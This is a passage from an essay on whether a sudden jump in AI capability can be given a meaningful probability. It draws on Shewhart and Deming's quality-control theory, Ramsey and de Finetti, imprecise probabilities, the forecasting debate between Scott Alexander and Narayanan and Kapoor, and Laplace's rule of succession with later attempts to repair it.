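Shewhart then said there is "no quantitative way of measuring" this degree of belief. As long as a process shows signs of being out of control, he wrote, we can't estimate how strongly to believe a prediction based on its data. This is the closest he came to saying that special causes have no usable prior. But he was saying that a correct degree of belief exists but can't be known. If that degree is a number, his position is one of the explanations that Keynes considered and rejected.

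Shewhart didn't rule out predictions about such processes, but he said that the statistician and the scientist must cooperate, and that the scientist may have more to contribute. He noted that physicists seldom repeat a measurement more than five or ten times under the same conditions. Their confidence in a result comes mostly from getting consistent answers by different methods. By the same reasoning, someone forecasting AI capabilities should give more weight to agreement among several kinds of evidence than to a long series of scores from one test.

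Deming, who edited the book, was harsher in his foreword. He wrote that without control, "any inference, statistical or otherwise, is little better than conjecture". "Or otherwise" seems to include the scientist's judgement, which Shewhart relied on when control was absent.

### Deming's analytic studies

In *On Probability As a Basis For Action*, Deming (1975) gave a fuller argument based on a distinction between two kinds of study. An enumerative study is about a fixed set of things, as when a buyer tests samples from a shipload of ore to decide what the cargo is worth. An analytic study is about the process that produces the things, and is done in order to act on future output. An example is comparing two varieties of wheat to decide which to plant.

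To tell enumerative problems from analytic ones, Deming imagined examining everything. If the buyer tests all the ore, she has her answer, apart from errors of measurement. If a farmer measures every stalk of last year's wheat, he still doesn't know which variety will do better next year. Similarly, anyone can count how many of 2,000 customer questions an AI system answered correctly last month, but the count doesn't settle how well its successor will do next year. A forecast of a jump in AI capability by 2028 is also analytic, because even a perfect record of all past AI progress wouldn't settle it.

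In an enumerative study, a statistician can make the sampling error as small as she likes by taking a larger sample. Deming held that in an analytic study she can't compute the risk of making the wrong decision, because nobody can collect enough data to predict future conditions or performance under them. The exact conditions of an experiment never recur. Two treatments that do equally well in one climate may differ greatly in another, and a machine that runs well in a three-week trial may break down after a few months. Deming quoted an airline's assurance that nine of its new aircraft would have 1,250 hours of testing "under all conditions" before entering service, and asked how past tests could cover every future condition.

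Deming did allow conditional probabilities. If researchers randomly assign patients in one clinic to two treatments, they can calculate the probability of being wrong when they say the treatments differ for those patients. Applying the result elsewhere requires knowledge of medicine, which statistical formulas don't provide. When Deming worked for a railway, two years of tests had shown that the number of loaded cars in a train had little to do with the average weight of iron ore in each car. Statistical theory couldn't show that this would still be true the following year, but the engineers and accountants were confident it would be, and the finding proved useful.

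Deming was right that data alone can't give the risk, but this is true of nearly every forecast that people act on. A life insurer sets prices for future customers using the deaths of past ones, and it can't sample the future either. Even predicting Shewhart's coin tosses is an analytic problem, because the tosses are thirty years away. People trust that forecast because they have good reason to think that coins will behave the same way in thirty years. Deming's argument therefore shows that a forecast of AI progress depends on a judgement about how similar the coming years will be to the past, and that we can't tell from the size of the data set whether that judgement is sound. It doesn't distinguish events that have probabilities from events that lack them.

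### The zero-prior argument

The encyclopaedia article attributes a stronger argument to "most statisticians" of the Shewhart–Deming school. The argument is that special causes come as a surprise because no one had experienced or thought of them, that their prior probability was in effect zero, and that any subjective probability for them is therefore bound to be badly calibrated. The article gives no source for this argument and names no statistician who holds it. Shewhart's charts and Deming's case against computing the risk in analytic studies rest on different reasoning.

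The argument is right that a forecaster makes a mistake if she counts only the routes to a jump that she can list. But most special causes in a factory aren't surprises of this kind. Shewhart wrote that engineers starting up a new process can usually point to differences in raw materials, humidity or tool wear that may turn out to be assignable causes. He also noted that the same cause may recur many times. In a 1972 report to the managers of a large company, Deming described special causes as local problems that a production worker can correct once a chart has revealed them. The encyclopaedia article's own examples include power surges and operators who fall asleep, which are easy to imagine in advance.

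When a cause recurs, we can count how often it happens and estimate its probability. If a workshop has broken 24 drill bits in 500 working days, and breakages happen at random at a steady rate, the chance of at least one in the next five working days is about 21%. Some later statistical models of control charts use a rate like this for special causes.

Even causes that nobody foresaw can be counted afterwards. Suppose a factory's charts revealed six such causes in five years, or 1.2 a year. If the rate stays the same, there is a 70% chance of at least one more next year, though no one can say what it will be. A forecaster can therefore expect some surprise even after giving each particular surprise a prior of zero. The calculation is weakest in assuming a steady rate, which is easier to defend for a factory than for AI.

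The zero-prior argument also doesn't show that surprises belong in the third domain, where probabilities are meaningless. It concludes that forecasters' probabilities for surprises are badly calibrated, and a meaningless number can't be badly calibrated. If those probabilities are always too low, someone with a record of the forecasters' past forecasts can correct them by raising them.

### A chart that needs no prior

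The manager of the fuse factory could make her chart from the mean and standard deviation of past results, without estimating how likely a bad batch of wire was. Special causes may still have probabilities, just as fires do, even though a smoke alarm works without anyone entering the probability of a fire. People may associate Shewhart's methods with the idea that special causes have no probability because the charts can be made without one.

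The manager does need a rough prior to decide what to do about a signal. Suppose the only fault she has to worry about is the one that raises the failure rate to 6%. If it is present one week in ten, about 87% of her signals are real. If it is present one week in a thousand, only about 6% are, and most of her searches are a waste of time:

| How often the fault is present | Chance of a signal from the fault, per week | Chance of a false alarm, per week | Share of signals that are real |
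|---|---|---|---|
| One week in 10 | 2.3% | 0.3% | 87% |
| One week in 1,000 | 0.02% | 0.4% | 6% |

Shewhart also observed that engineers almost always found a cause behind a point outside the limits when they first charted a process, but seldom did once they had brought it under control. His rule worked without a stated prior partly because he used it where special causes were common. Someone who watches for AI jumps with a similar rule can also do without a prior, but that doesn't show whether a forecaster can have one.

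### How far the comparison with AI holds

A factory process has a stable level, but AI capability keeps rising, so a chart of AI results has to plot each reading's distance from a trend line. Suppose an index of AI capability has gone 100, 110, 120, 130, 140 in successive years, and that readings usually fall within nine points of the trend. On a chart centred on the average of those readings, with limits at 111 and 129, the next year's 150 would count as a signal, although it is exactly on trend. On a chart of distances from the trend line, a reading of 175 that year would be a signal because it is 25 points above the line, or two and a half years ahead.

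But subtracting the trend doesn't make the process stable. Shewhart treated a visible trend on a control chart as a possible sign of special causes, even if every point was inside the limits. Factory engineers try to keep conditions the same from one week to the next, while AI developers keep changing their training methods and how much computing power they use. By Shewhart's standard, AI progress is not in statistical control, and there is little reason to think it ever has been.

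If prediction without control is little better than conjecture, as the quality-control school held, then so is the prediction that AI will stay on trend. Shewhart wrote, after recommending a book on business cycles, that time series seem to "give little basis for prediction". A sceptic can't reject a 10% chance of a jump on these grounds and still plan as though the chance of no jump were close to 100%.

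There is also much less data for AI. Shewhart thought an engineer would seldom be justified in declaring a process in control with fewer than 25 groups of four measurements, and he wrote that control can't be reached when only a few pieces of a product are made. An AI index with one reading a year would take 25 years to produce even 25 single readings. More frequent readings would help, but many might come from the same few models and so rise or fall together.

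The two cases also differ in what happens after a signal. The factory manager throws out the bad wire, and the failure rate goes back to 4%. If a new training method produces a jump in AI capability, developers keep it and build on it, so later progress starts from a higher level and may also be faster. Each jump may therefore change the process that produces later ones, and a forecaster who counts past jumps has to ask whether the last one made another more likely. A workshop that replaces a drill bit doesn't have this problem, because it can expect the new bit to last about as long as the old one.

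## Philosophical arguments over whether every rational belief has a number

Keynes never explained why it would be a mistake to hold a definite degree of belief about a new invention. Ramsey, a younger colleague at Cambridge, didn't think it was one. In 1926 he wrote an essay on how to measure degrees of belief, and defenders of numerical forecasts still rely on its argument. Scholars dispute how much of that argument Keynes accepted.

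### Ramsey's way of measuring belief

In *Truth and Probability*, published posthumously in 1931, Ramsey doubted that anyone, himself included, could perceive Keynes's logical relations, since people agree so little about them. He observed that even for statements as simple as "This is red" and "That is blue", no one claims to know what probability one gives the other.

A follower of Keynes can reply that people also disagree about difficult proofs, and that this doesn't make logic a matter of opinion. But mathematicians can check a proof line by line, and nobody has a comparable way to check whether the evidence about AI gives a sudden jump a probability of 0.1 or no particular probability.

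Ramsey proposed treating a belief as a disposition to act. In one of his examples, a traveller at a crossroads thinks she knows the right road, and sees a man across the fields whom she could ask. How far she would walk to ask him depends on how sure she is. Suppose the wrong road would delay her by an hour, and she would accept a detour of at most 12 minutes. If her credence that she has the right road is p, going on without asking would delay her by (1 − p) × 60 minutes on average. That equals 12 minutes when p is 80%, so we can infer that her credence is 80% without offering her a bet.

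Monetary bets are a poor measure of belief, because a dollar matters less to a rich person and some people dislike gambling. Ramsey got around this with propositions that a person doesn't care about in themselves, such as whether a stranger's house number is odd. Suppose she prefers a concert ticket to a book, but doesn't mind whether she gets the ticket if the number is odd and the book if it's even, or the reverse. Her credence that the number is odd must then be 50%. With one such proposition, an experimenter can work out how much more she values one thing than another, then use those values to measure her other credences.

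The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti independently developed much the same theory. In his version, the forecaster names a price for a ticket that pays $1 if an event happens, and an opponent then decides whether to buy tickets from her or sell them to her at that price. This gives her a reason to name the price at which she would be equally willing to buy or sell. De Finetti held that a probability is nothing more than this price.

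### What a sure loss proves

The simplest Dutch book needs only two tickets. Suppose a forecaster charges 30 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if a jump comes by the end of 2028, and 60 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if no jump comes by then. If someone buys both, she takes in 90 cents but must pay out $1, because exactly one ticket will win. She loses 10 cents whether or not a jump comes, and the buyer needs to know nothing about AI. If her prices added up to more than $1, he could make her lose by selling her both tickets. She avoids a sure loss only if the prices add up to exactly $1.

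The betting argument proves that her numbers have to be consistent with one another. It doesn't show which numbers the evidence supports, because prices of 30 and 70 cents pass the test, and so do 1 and 99, or 99 and 1. Ramsey knew this, and he separated a "lesser logic" of consistency, which includes the betting argument, from a "larger logic" about which beliefs are reasonable.

The argument also doesn't prove that a bettor must have a single price for each ticket. De Finetti's opponent can buy and sell at the same price only because the rules of the game require it. A currency dealer buys euros at one price and sells them at a higher one, and nobody can use the difference to make her lose money.

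### Beliefs without a single price

The statistician Peter Walley and the philosophers Isaac Levi and James Joyce defended theories in which a rational belief need not have a single betting price. Suppose a forecaster will buy a ticket that pays $1 if a jump happens for 10 cents or less, sell one for 40 cents or more, and do neither at prices in between. To be consistent, she buys tickets against a jump for 60 cents or less and sells them for 90 cents or more. She has no single probability for a jump, yet these prices don't expose her to a sure loss. A bettor who buys both kinds of ticket from her pays at least $1.30 for a certain dollar, and one who sells her both kinds gets at most 70 cents and has to pay out a dollar.

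The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) describes the usual mathematical model, which replaces a single probability function p with a set of functions, P, each like a member of a committee. The lower probability of a jump is the lowest value any member assigns it (here 10%), and the upper probability is the highest (40%). The upper probability of a jump is always 1 minus the lower probability of no jump, which is why her prices for the two tickets mirror each other.

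The two end points leave out some of what the committee believes. It might give a jump by the end of 2027 a range of 5–30% and a jump by the end of 2028 a range of 10–40%. Every member gives the later date at least as high a probability as the earlier one, but the ranges alone don't show this because they overlap. Keynes's idea that people can sometimes rank probabilities they can't measure fits this model well.

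Levi and Walley distinguished two things a forecaster may mean by "between 10% and 40%". She may have a definite credence, or think a correct one exists, but be unable to identify it. This resembles Shewhart's view that there is a right degree of belief which nobody can measure. Or she may have looked as hard as she can and found that she has no single credence. Defenders of single numbers usually allow the first case and attribute it to limited introspection or computing power. The philosopher Mark Kaplan argued that even a perfect reasoner should sometimes be in the second, because settling on one number when the evidence is thin is "not giving evidence its due".

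The second state does show in behaviour, but it takes more than one choice to see it. A forecaster offered a jump ticket or 25 cents in cash has to take one of them in either state, so someone might object that the difference has no effect on what people do. But if the cash is then raised to 26 cents, a forecaster who thought the ticket worth exactly 25 cents will prefer the cash, while one with a range of 10–40% will be as undecided as before.

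### Ellsberg's urn

In 1961 the economist Daniel Ellsberg described a choice in which many people act as if they had no single credence. An urn holds 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in an unknown proportion. Each bet below pays the same prize.

| Bet wins if the marble is | Chance of winning if none of the 60 are blue | Chance of winning if all 60 are blue |
|---|---|---|
| red | 1/3 | 1/3 |
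| blue | 0 | 2/3 |
| not blue | 1 | 1/3 |
| not red | 2/3 | 2/3 |

Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, and would also rather bet on "not red" than on "not blue". No single set of credences produces both preferences, because the first requires thinking red more likely than blue, while the second requires thinking blue or yellow more likely than red or yellow, and therefore blue more likely than red. Both choices make sense if a committee whose members give blue anything from 0 to 2/3 represents the bettor's beliefs, and the bettor is wary of bets that could turn out to have poor odds.

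Experimenters have found this pattern many times, though some recent experiments suggest it is less common than textbooks imply. The economists Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein explained it without ranges of probabilities. They argued that in ordinary life, a stranger who offers you a bet probably knows something you don't, so people have learned to avoid bets whose odds the other side could have rigged. If so, people in the experiments are following this habit in a setting where it doesn't apply.

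Ellsberg's urn is evidence about how people choose, but showing that they choose well takes a further argument. The experiment does suggest that a planner who hears two forecasts of 10%, one backed by decades of records and the other by a hunch, will probably treat them differently.

### The pair of bets that a range lets you refuse

The philosopher Adam Elga argued that ranges lead people to turn down free money. Take the forecaster with the range of 10–40%. She knows that someone will offer her a ticket on a jump for 20 cents and then a ticket against a jump for 70 cents. Her theory doesn't require her to buy at either price, so she may refuse both. But together the tickets cost 90 cents and are certain to pay a dollar. A forecaster with a single credence would always buy at least one, because if she thinks the jump ticket is worth less than 20 cents, she must think the other is worth more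 than 80, and it costs only 70.

She could treat the offers as a package and buy both. Elga replied that this doesn't work for someone who cares only about money and values every dollar equally. When the second offer arrives, she has learned nothing new about AI, so whether she bought the first ticket shouldn't affect whether the second is a good buy. Chandler answered that Elga hadn't shown that only single credences satisfy this principle, and that at least one version of the range theory, though not all, satisfies a slightly weaker one.

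Elga's case is also milder than a sure loss, because the forecaster who refuses both tickets ends up with the money she started with. But she misses a sure gain, and governments could easily do the same. One programme may be worth having only if a jump comes, and another only if it doesn't. An official who judges each by itself may find neither justified, even when the pair would be worth its price whether or not a jump comes.

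### Learning something and becoming less sure

Evidence can widen a range of probabilities, an effect philosophers call dilation. The philosopher Roger White illustrated this with a puzzle, adapted here to AI. A forecaster gives a range of 20–80% to the claim that a certain laboratory has already trained a model that counts as a jump. An employee who knows the truth paints "yes" on one side of a fair coin and "no" on the other, putting the true answer on the heads side. The paint hides which side is heads. The forecaster tosses the coin, and it lands with "yes" showing.

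Before the forecaster looked, her credence in heads was exactly 50%. Now "yes" is showing, so either the laboratory has the model and the coin landed heads, or it doesn't and the coin landed tails. A committee member who thought it 20% likely that the laboratory has the model therefore now gives heads 20%, and one who thought it 80% likely gives heads 80%. The forecaster's credence in heads has spread from 50% to a range of 20–80%, and it would have spread to the same range if "no" had come up. It seems odd that looking made her credence less precise when she knew beforehand that either answer would have that effect.

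Losing her opinion about the coin looks less odd when you consider the alternative. Once she sees "yes", the coin landed heads if and only if the laboratory has the model, so the two claims must have the same credence. If she keeps 50% for heads, she must also adopt 50% for the model, and she would have learned something about the laboratory from a coin toss. It seems better to accept that a question she could answer has become tied to one she can't. Eva and Stern show in *Comparative Opinion Loss* that similar losses of opinion arise in a much broader class of theories, so dropping ranges is not enough to avoid them.

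### A range that never moves

If the evidence about a jump supported no estimate of its probability, the justified range would seem to be everything from 0 to 1. This comes close to Keynes's strongest claim, since a forecaster with that range can't say whether a jump is more or less likely than heads on a coin toss, or even than ten heads in a row.

Such a forecaster can't learn. Suppose she sees a laboratory result that triples the odds of a jump. A committee member who started at 1% goes to about 3%, but another who started at 0.3% goes to about 1%. For any probability, however low, some member still holds it after the update. The table compares her with forecasters who started with narrower ranges, and assumes that further results are independent of one another.

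| Range at the start | After one such result | After ten |
|---|---|---|
| 10–40% | 25–67% | above 99.9% |
| 1–99% | 3–99.7% | above 99.8% |
| 0–100% | 0–100% | 0–100% |

Philosophers call this belief inertia. Vallinder, in *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia*, argues that it spreads to nearly everything a person believes if she has to include every probability function compatible with her evidence. She can avoid it by excluding the most extreme functions, but then she needs a reason to exclude them. *Evidentialism, Inertia, and Imprecise Probability* describes the resulting dilemma for people who adopted ranges so that their beliefs would reflect only their evidence. To avoid inertia, they seem forced to add something that didn't come from the evidence. Bradley (2022), in *How to be an imprecise impermissivist*, treats the ability to learn as a requirement of rational belief,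 alongside avoiding sure loss, and shows that a large class of ranges meets it.

Bradley's requirement seems right for AI. Almost everyone who doubts forecasts of jumps would think a jump more likely if ten separate laboratory results all pointed to one. Anyone who would respond this way already rejects the range from 0 to 1 as a description of their belief, even if they say they don't know how likely a jump is.

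### The same dispute over AI

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, defended probabilities for one-off events in *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* (2024). He pointed to Samotsvety, a forecasting team with an outstanding record. When the team gives events a 17% chance, about 17% of them happen. Anyone who replaced the 17% with 38% would make worse decisions in the long run, and the team raises the number when news makes the event more likely. Alexander argued that a number that behaves in every way like the probability of an event is the probability of that event. He said that people who dislike the word "probability" can call the number a "shmrobability" and use it the same way.

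Alexander's argument rebuts the claim that one number for a one-off event is as good as another. It is a weaker defence of numbers for AI, because forecasters with a good record on questions such as whether Congress will impeach a president may not do as well on stranger ones. Alexander accepted that probabilities about AI are "more lightly held" than those about Mars landings, but said a probability is still the clearest way to state such an opinion. He thought anyone who wants to know how much evidence supports a number can ask.

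Alexander also wrote that someone with no knowledge of whether AI could destroy the world should give it 50%. This has the same problem that Keynes found with the book of unknown colour. It also raises what Peden (2021), in *Probability and arguments*, calls the Problem of the Priors, in which neutral starting points for many separate claims combine into a strong opinion about the claims taken together. If a forecaster gives each of ten measures of AI capability a 50% chance of a jump and treats them as independent, she is 99.9% sure that at least one will jump, purely out of ignorance. Alexander didn't need the claim, since he went on to say that nobody is that ignorant. People know, for example, that most technologies don't destroy the world.

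A few months later, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor were more sceptical in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). They said they largely agreed with Alexander in principle. But they argued that nobody has a sound way to estimate the probability that AI will cause human extinction, and that governments shouldn't restrict people's freedom based on numbers nobody can justify to them.

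A forecaster could try to convince a sceptic of a probability in three ways. She could count similar events, as car insurers do, but nothing like extinction by AI has happened. She could deduce the probability from a theory. Astronomers can do this for large asteroid impacts by extrapolating from the thousands of small ones they have seen, but there is no comparable theory of AI progress. Or she could offer her own judgement. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, after participants had spent months trying to persuade one another, the median AI expert gave extinction by AI before 2100 a 3% chance and the median superforecaster gave it 0.38%.

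A track record doesn't show which forecaster to believe. Narayanan and Kapoor imagined two forecasters who are perfect except that one never gives a probability below 1%, even for events with a one-in-a-million chance. They calculated that the better forecaster would need about a trillion forecasts to have a 95% chance of getting the better Brier score.

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that AI risk probabilities "lack meaningful epistemic foundations". They also tried to distinguish between kinds of risk. When astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, whether it would hit was already determined, and further measurement settled the question. Narayanan and Kapoor called such risks speculative and included catastrophe from misaligned AI among them. They considered nuclear war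 different because more observation wouldn't do much to settle whether it will happen.

Alexander and his co-authors rejected the distinction in the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. They wrote that someone with complete foreknowledge would also give nuclear war a probability of either 0% or 100%, and that forecasters disagree about that risk too. On the forecasting site Metaculus, a quarter of the estimates for a nuclear war before 2050 were below 16% and a quarter were above 40%. They accepted that AI is harder to forecast, but only by degree. They also warned against reasoning that when you are uncertain enough about a danger, you should act as if you were certain it was safe. Their argument is stronger on this point, because doing nothing also means betting that a sudden jump in capability won't come.

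In 2026 each side made a concession. Kapoor and Narayanan wrote in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* that precaution is sometimes warranted, but that restrictions based on harms nobody has yet observed need a stronger justification. This claim is about the burden of proof and can be true even if every forecast is meaningful. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026), Alexander asked two AI forecasting systems for the probability of a treaty between the US and China to slow AI down, enforced by cryptographic checks on data centres. Their estimates were 1% and 2.2%. Alexander, who supports such a treaty, disregarded the estimates because he thought such systems were probably not good at this kind of question. He admitted that this looked bad. His reasoning is also close to what Narayanan and Kapoor had argued about human forecasters two years earlier.

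### From catastrophe to capability jumps

Narayanan and Kapoor directed their 2024 argument at forecasts of extinction and exempted forecasts of AI milestones, which they called "more achievable and meaningful". A forecaster who has predicted earlier milestones well gives people some reason to trust her on later ones. Forecasts of sudden jumps fall somewhere between the two. Technologies have jumped before, so a forecaster has past cases to count, though she can dispute how similar they are. If she defined the jump properly, anyone can score her forecast when the date arrives.

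Skill at forecasting jumps in AI capability is also hard to measure, but much less so. If one forecaster correctly gives each of many jumps a 10% chance and a rival gives each 20%, the first needs a little over a hundred independent forecasts, not a trillion, to have a 95% chance of a better Brier score. Yearly forecasts about a single index would take more than a century to reach that number. Forecasts of smaller jumps on many indices would reach it sooner, but one advance could move several indices at once, so the forecasts might not be independent.

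Narayanan and Kapoor also suspected that estimates of extinction run too high, because people who worry about AI are drawn to forecasting it. The recent errors that Todd collected in forecasts of capabilities were underestimates. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about legitimacy depends on what a government does with the number. It has force against a ban on some kinds of AI research, but much less against a plan to keep spare staff at a cybersecurity agency. One objection, published in Lawfare, is that their principle, that states shouldn't limit freedom because of beliefs reasonable people can reject, would also invalidate a great many existing laws.

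Narayanan and Kapoor and their critics at the AI Futures Project agree that AI will probably take over AI research gradually, with no single moment of discontinuity. That doesn't make a jump unlikely, because a jump measured in years of progress at the old rate requires only a steep curve, and the AI Futures Project pointed out that a continuous curve can be extremely steep.

Alexander's own estimates show how hard it is to forecast the speed of such a takeover. In *My AI Opinions* (2026), he gave a 25% chance that AI will take less than a year to go from being able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs to clearly outdoing the greatest human geniuses in 90% of fields. He gave a 50% chance that it will take less than four years and a 75% chance that it will take less than ten. Yet he called the speed at which AI will improve itself one of the biggest blank spots in his thinking, and doubted that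 anyone else knew it. The wide range of times expresses some of that doubt, but it can't express doubt about the 25% itself.

*Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), a paper from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, proposed a way to report that doubt. Imagine you have seen three sides of a die, one with a star and two blank. You know that at least 1/6 of the sides have a star and, because two are blank, that at most 4/6 do. You might still guess that the chance of a star is 1/3, the share among the sides you have seen. Lohn calls the 1/6 Belief and the 4/6 Plausibility, and the gap between them is ignorance.

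Applied to AI, the method distinguishes forecasts that would look identical as a single probability. One expert may be 25% certain that something will happen and 75% certain that it won't. Another may have evidence worth 0.1% in favour and 0.3% against, with the remaining 99.6% representing ignorance. Both could report a probability of 25%, because 0.1% is a quarter of the second expert's 0.4% total evidence. Lohn suggests that officials who hear a probability should also ask how strong the evidence is for and against the event. Alexander would presumably not object, since he had invited people to ask.

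### What "meaningless" can still mean

A forecast of a 10% chance of a well-defined jump in AI capability by the end of 2028 has content. It commits the forecaster to accept some bets and refuse others, she can use it to work out how far to revise her estimate when new evidence comes in, and anyone can score it once the year is over.

The number can still be meaningless in a weaker sense, because nothing in the evidence picks out 10%. Ramsey and de Finetti showed only that someone who gives a jump a 10% chance must, to be consistent, give 90% to no jump. Two careful people could study the same evidence and settle on 5% and 20%, and neither could point to a mistake in the other's reasoning. The figure then depends partly on the evidence and partly on the forecaster's own judgment, and a range such as 5–20% would represent the evidence alone more accurately.

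A sceptic who says that 40% or 90% would have been just as good needs the much stronger claim that the evidence rules out no probability. The problem with that claim is that someone who starts with a probability range of 0 to 1 can learn nothing about how likely jumps are, however many she sees.

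## Statistical methods for giving a probability to something that has not happened

To learn from evidence, a forecaster has to start with a probability range narrower than 0 to 1. If the event has never happened, she has no past cases to count. Statisticians can still estimate its probability in several ways, but each relies on an assumption that doesn't come from the data and often affects the estimate more than the data do.

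### Laplace's rule of succession

The oldest method still in use comes from the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. If an event has happened in s of n trials, his rule of succession gives it a probability of (s + 1)/(n + 2) in the next one. An event that hasn't happened in n years therefore has a probability of 1/(n + 2) next year. The probability falls a little with each further year that passes without the event, and over several years the rule gives:

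chance of at least one event in the next m years = m ÷ (n + m + 1)

Suppose AI has never had a jump of 100 years or more. Someone who starts counting in 1956, when a workshop at Dartmouth College launched the field, has 70 years without one. The rule gives her 10/81, or 12%, for the next ten years. Someone who agrees with her on every fact about AI but starts counting in 2012, when deep learning began to take over the field, has only 14 years without one and gets 10/25, or 40%.

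The answers differ so much because the rule starts by giving a jump a 50% chance in the first year. Laplace assumed that the event has the same unknown chance in every trial and that, before any trials, all values of this chance from 0 to 1 are equally likely. The average of those values is 50%. Only years without a jump lower this figure, and 14 of them lower it much less than 70 do.

Keynes attacked Laplace's rule in chapter XXX of the *Treatise*. He thought Laplace had mistaken probabilities that have no numerical value for ones whose value is unknown. Even if the value exists, he argued, someone who doesn't know it also doesn't know how probable each possible value is, and so has no basis for treating them all as equally likely.

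His simplest objection is that the rule can give events of which only one can happen probabilities that add up to more than 100%. If an event failed to happen on the only occasion when it could have, the rule gives it a probability of 1/3 next time. If four runners have each lost their only race and now race each other, the rule gives each a 1/3 chance of winning, for a total of 133%.

The statistician Karl Pearson defended the even spread as a fact of experience, saying that the proportions statisticians meet in practice don't cluster around any particular value. Keynes replied that they cluster heavily near 0 and 1. For example, someone estimating what share of a population has red hair, or is called Jones, shouldn't start by assuming that the share is as likely to be above half as below.

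Keynes also pointed out that a person can't spread belief evenly over every unknown chance at once. Suppose a jump needs both a new training method and enough computing power to use it, and that the two are independent. If the chance of each is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, there is an 85% probability that the chance of getting both is below one half. That probability would be 50% if a forecaster spread her belief evenly over the chance of a jump instead.

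He conceded that the rule's results look more plausible when the number of cases is large, but only slightly more. Laplace had used the rule to put the odds that the sun will rise tomorrow at 1,826,214 to 1. A German professor named Bobek used the same principles to show that the chance of the sun rising every day for the next 4,000 years is no more than about two-thirds.

These objections show that Laplace's rule cannot get a probability out of pure ignorance. A forecaster can still use it as a starting assumption, but has to defend that assumption like any other. For a very large jump in AI, the rule gives a 50% chance in the first year, which is hard to defend.

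### Two attempts to repair the rule

In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Davidson (2021) tried to correct the starting point of Laplace's rule. He was forecasting artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defined as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. After 64 years without AGI, the rule gave a 20% chance of it by 2036. But it would have given the researchers of 1956 a 91% chance of building AGI within ten years. Counting in two-year periods instead of years would have given 83%, and counting in months 99%.

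Laplace's rule works as if the forecaster had already seen one success and one failure before the first trial. Davidson mostly kept the one imaginary success but added many more imaginary failures. If the chance of success in the first year is 1/N, the formula becomes:

chance of at least one success in the next m years = m ÷ (N + n + m − 1)

Setting N to 2 gives Laplace's rule again. To choose a better N, Davidson looked at several reference classes, including ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field was trying to build. He listed 11 of these, and their median time to completion was 75 years. He called all his arguments of this kind fairly weak, but favoured a first-year chance between 1/1,000 and 1/100. His central value of 1/300 gave a 4% chance of AGI by 2036.

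Applied to the jump that has never happened, his formula gives these chances for the next ten years:

| Chance in the first year | Counting from 1956 | Counting from 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 12% | 40% |
| 1/100 | 5.6% | 8.1% |
| 1/300 | 2.6% | 3.1% |
| 1/1,000 | 0.9% | 1.0% |

When the first-year chance is low, the start date hardly affects the answer, which depends almost entirely on the first-year chance itself. Someone who picks 1/100 gets a figure several times higher than someone who picks 1/1,000, and 70 years of history give little evidence about which of them is right.

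Davidson also tried counting trials by inputs instead of years. He expected the number of AI researchers and the computing power used in AI to grow quickly, so there would be many such trials by 2036. His central estimate rose to 8% when he counted researchers' working years and to 15% when he counted computing power. After weighing the versions together, and giving a 10% initial weight to AGI being impossible, he settled on 8%, with a low estimate of 1% and a high estimate of 18%.

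A commenter on *Grokking Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a later explanation of the method, objected that it makes no sense to speak of a "first trial" for AGI. Davidson had already argued that the trials are unnecessary, because a forecaster can start directly from a probability distribution over the total time or effort that AGI will take. This answers the objection, but the forecaster still has to choose the distribution.

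The larger weakness is that the method ignores all evidence about how close AI is to the goal. Davidson acknowledged this and offered his figure only as a prior to be revised with other evidence. In 2021 he thought the omission made his near-term figures too high, because AI systems then fell far short of AGI. By 2026 the omitted evidence suggested they were too low, and Lifland and colleagues gave far higher chances for the automation of white-collar work.

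Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, published by Epoch AI, addressed the problem that the rule's answer depends on the unit of time chosen. In their example, two seismologists study a region that has had no earthquake for a decade. One treats the decade as a single trial and gets a 33% chance of an earthquake in the next decade. The other treats it as ten yearly trials and gets 48%. As the trials get shorter, the answer approaches 50%. In general, after T years without the event, the chance of at least one in the next t years approaches t ÷ (T + t), which is the formula Sevilla and Erdil recommended.

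One derivation starts from an even spread over the logarithm of the event's rate, so changing the unit of time makes no difference. But this spread puts so much weight on extremely low rates that, after any period without an event, it gives a probability of zero that one will ever happen. To avoid this, the derivation adds one imaginary event to the record. When no real event has happened yet, the resulting probability comes entirely from that addition.

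The new formula gives a jump that has never been seen a 12.5% chance of happening in the next ten years if counting starts in 1956, and a 42% chance if it starts in 2012. The result no longer depends on the unit of time, but the choice of start date matters as much as before. Sevilla and Erdil warned that the rule does badly when background knowledge suggests a long wait and the record is short, as is the case for someone who starts counting in 2012.

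Their formula does much better once events have happened. They estimated the chance of an earthquake of magnitude 8 or more in Chile between mid-2022 and the start of 2030. With data from only the last three such earthquakes, their formula gave 62%, while Laplace's rule with monthly trials gave 76%. With data from the last fourteen, which go back to 1906, their formula gave 55.6% and Laplace's rule with yearly trials gave 60.5%.

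### Estimating the chance of something new

In 1703 the philosopher Gottfried Leibniz warned the mathematician Jacob Bernoulli against predicting deaths from past records alone. New diseases keep breaking out, he wrote, so past deaths do not limit what may happen in future. Keynes, who quoted the passage, agreed with Leibniz. Laplace's rule does not help with a new disease, because someone has to think of the disease before they can count the years without it.

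It is possible, though, to estimate how likely the next case is to be of some new kind, without naming the kind. The method grew out of Alan Turing's codebreaking at Bletchley Park in the Second World War, and his statistical assistant, I. J. Good, published work on it afterwards. The Good–Turing estimate is simple, as Cohen and Sackrowitz (1990), in *Admissibility of Estimators of the Probability of Unobserved Outcomes*, describe it:

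chance that the next case is of a new kind = number of kinds seen exactly once ÷ number of cases

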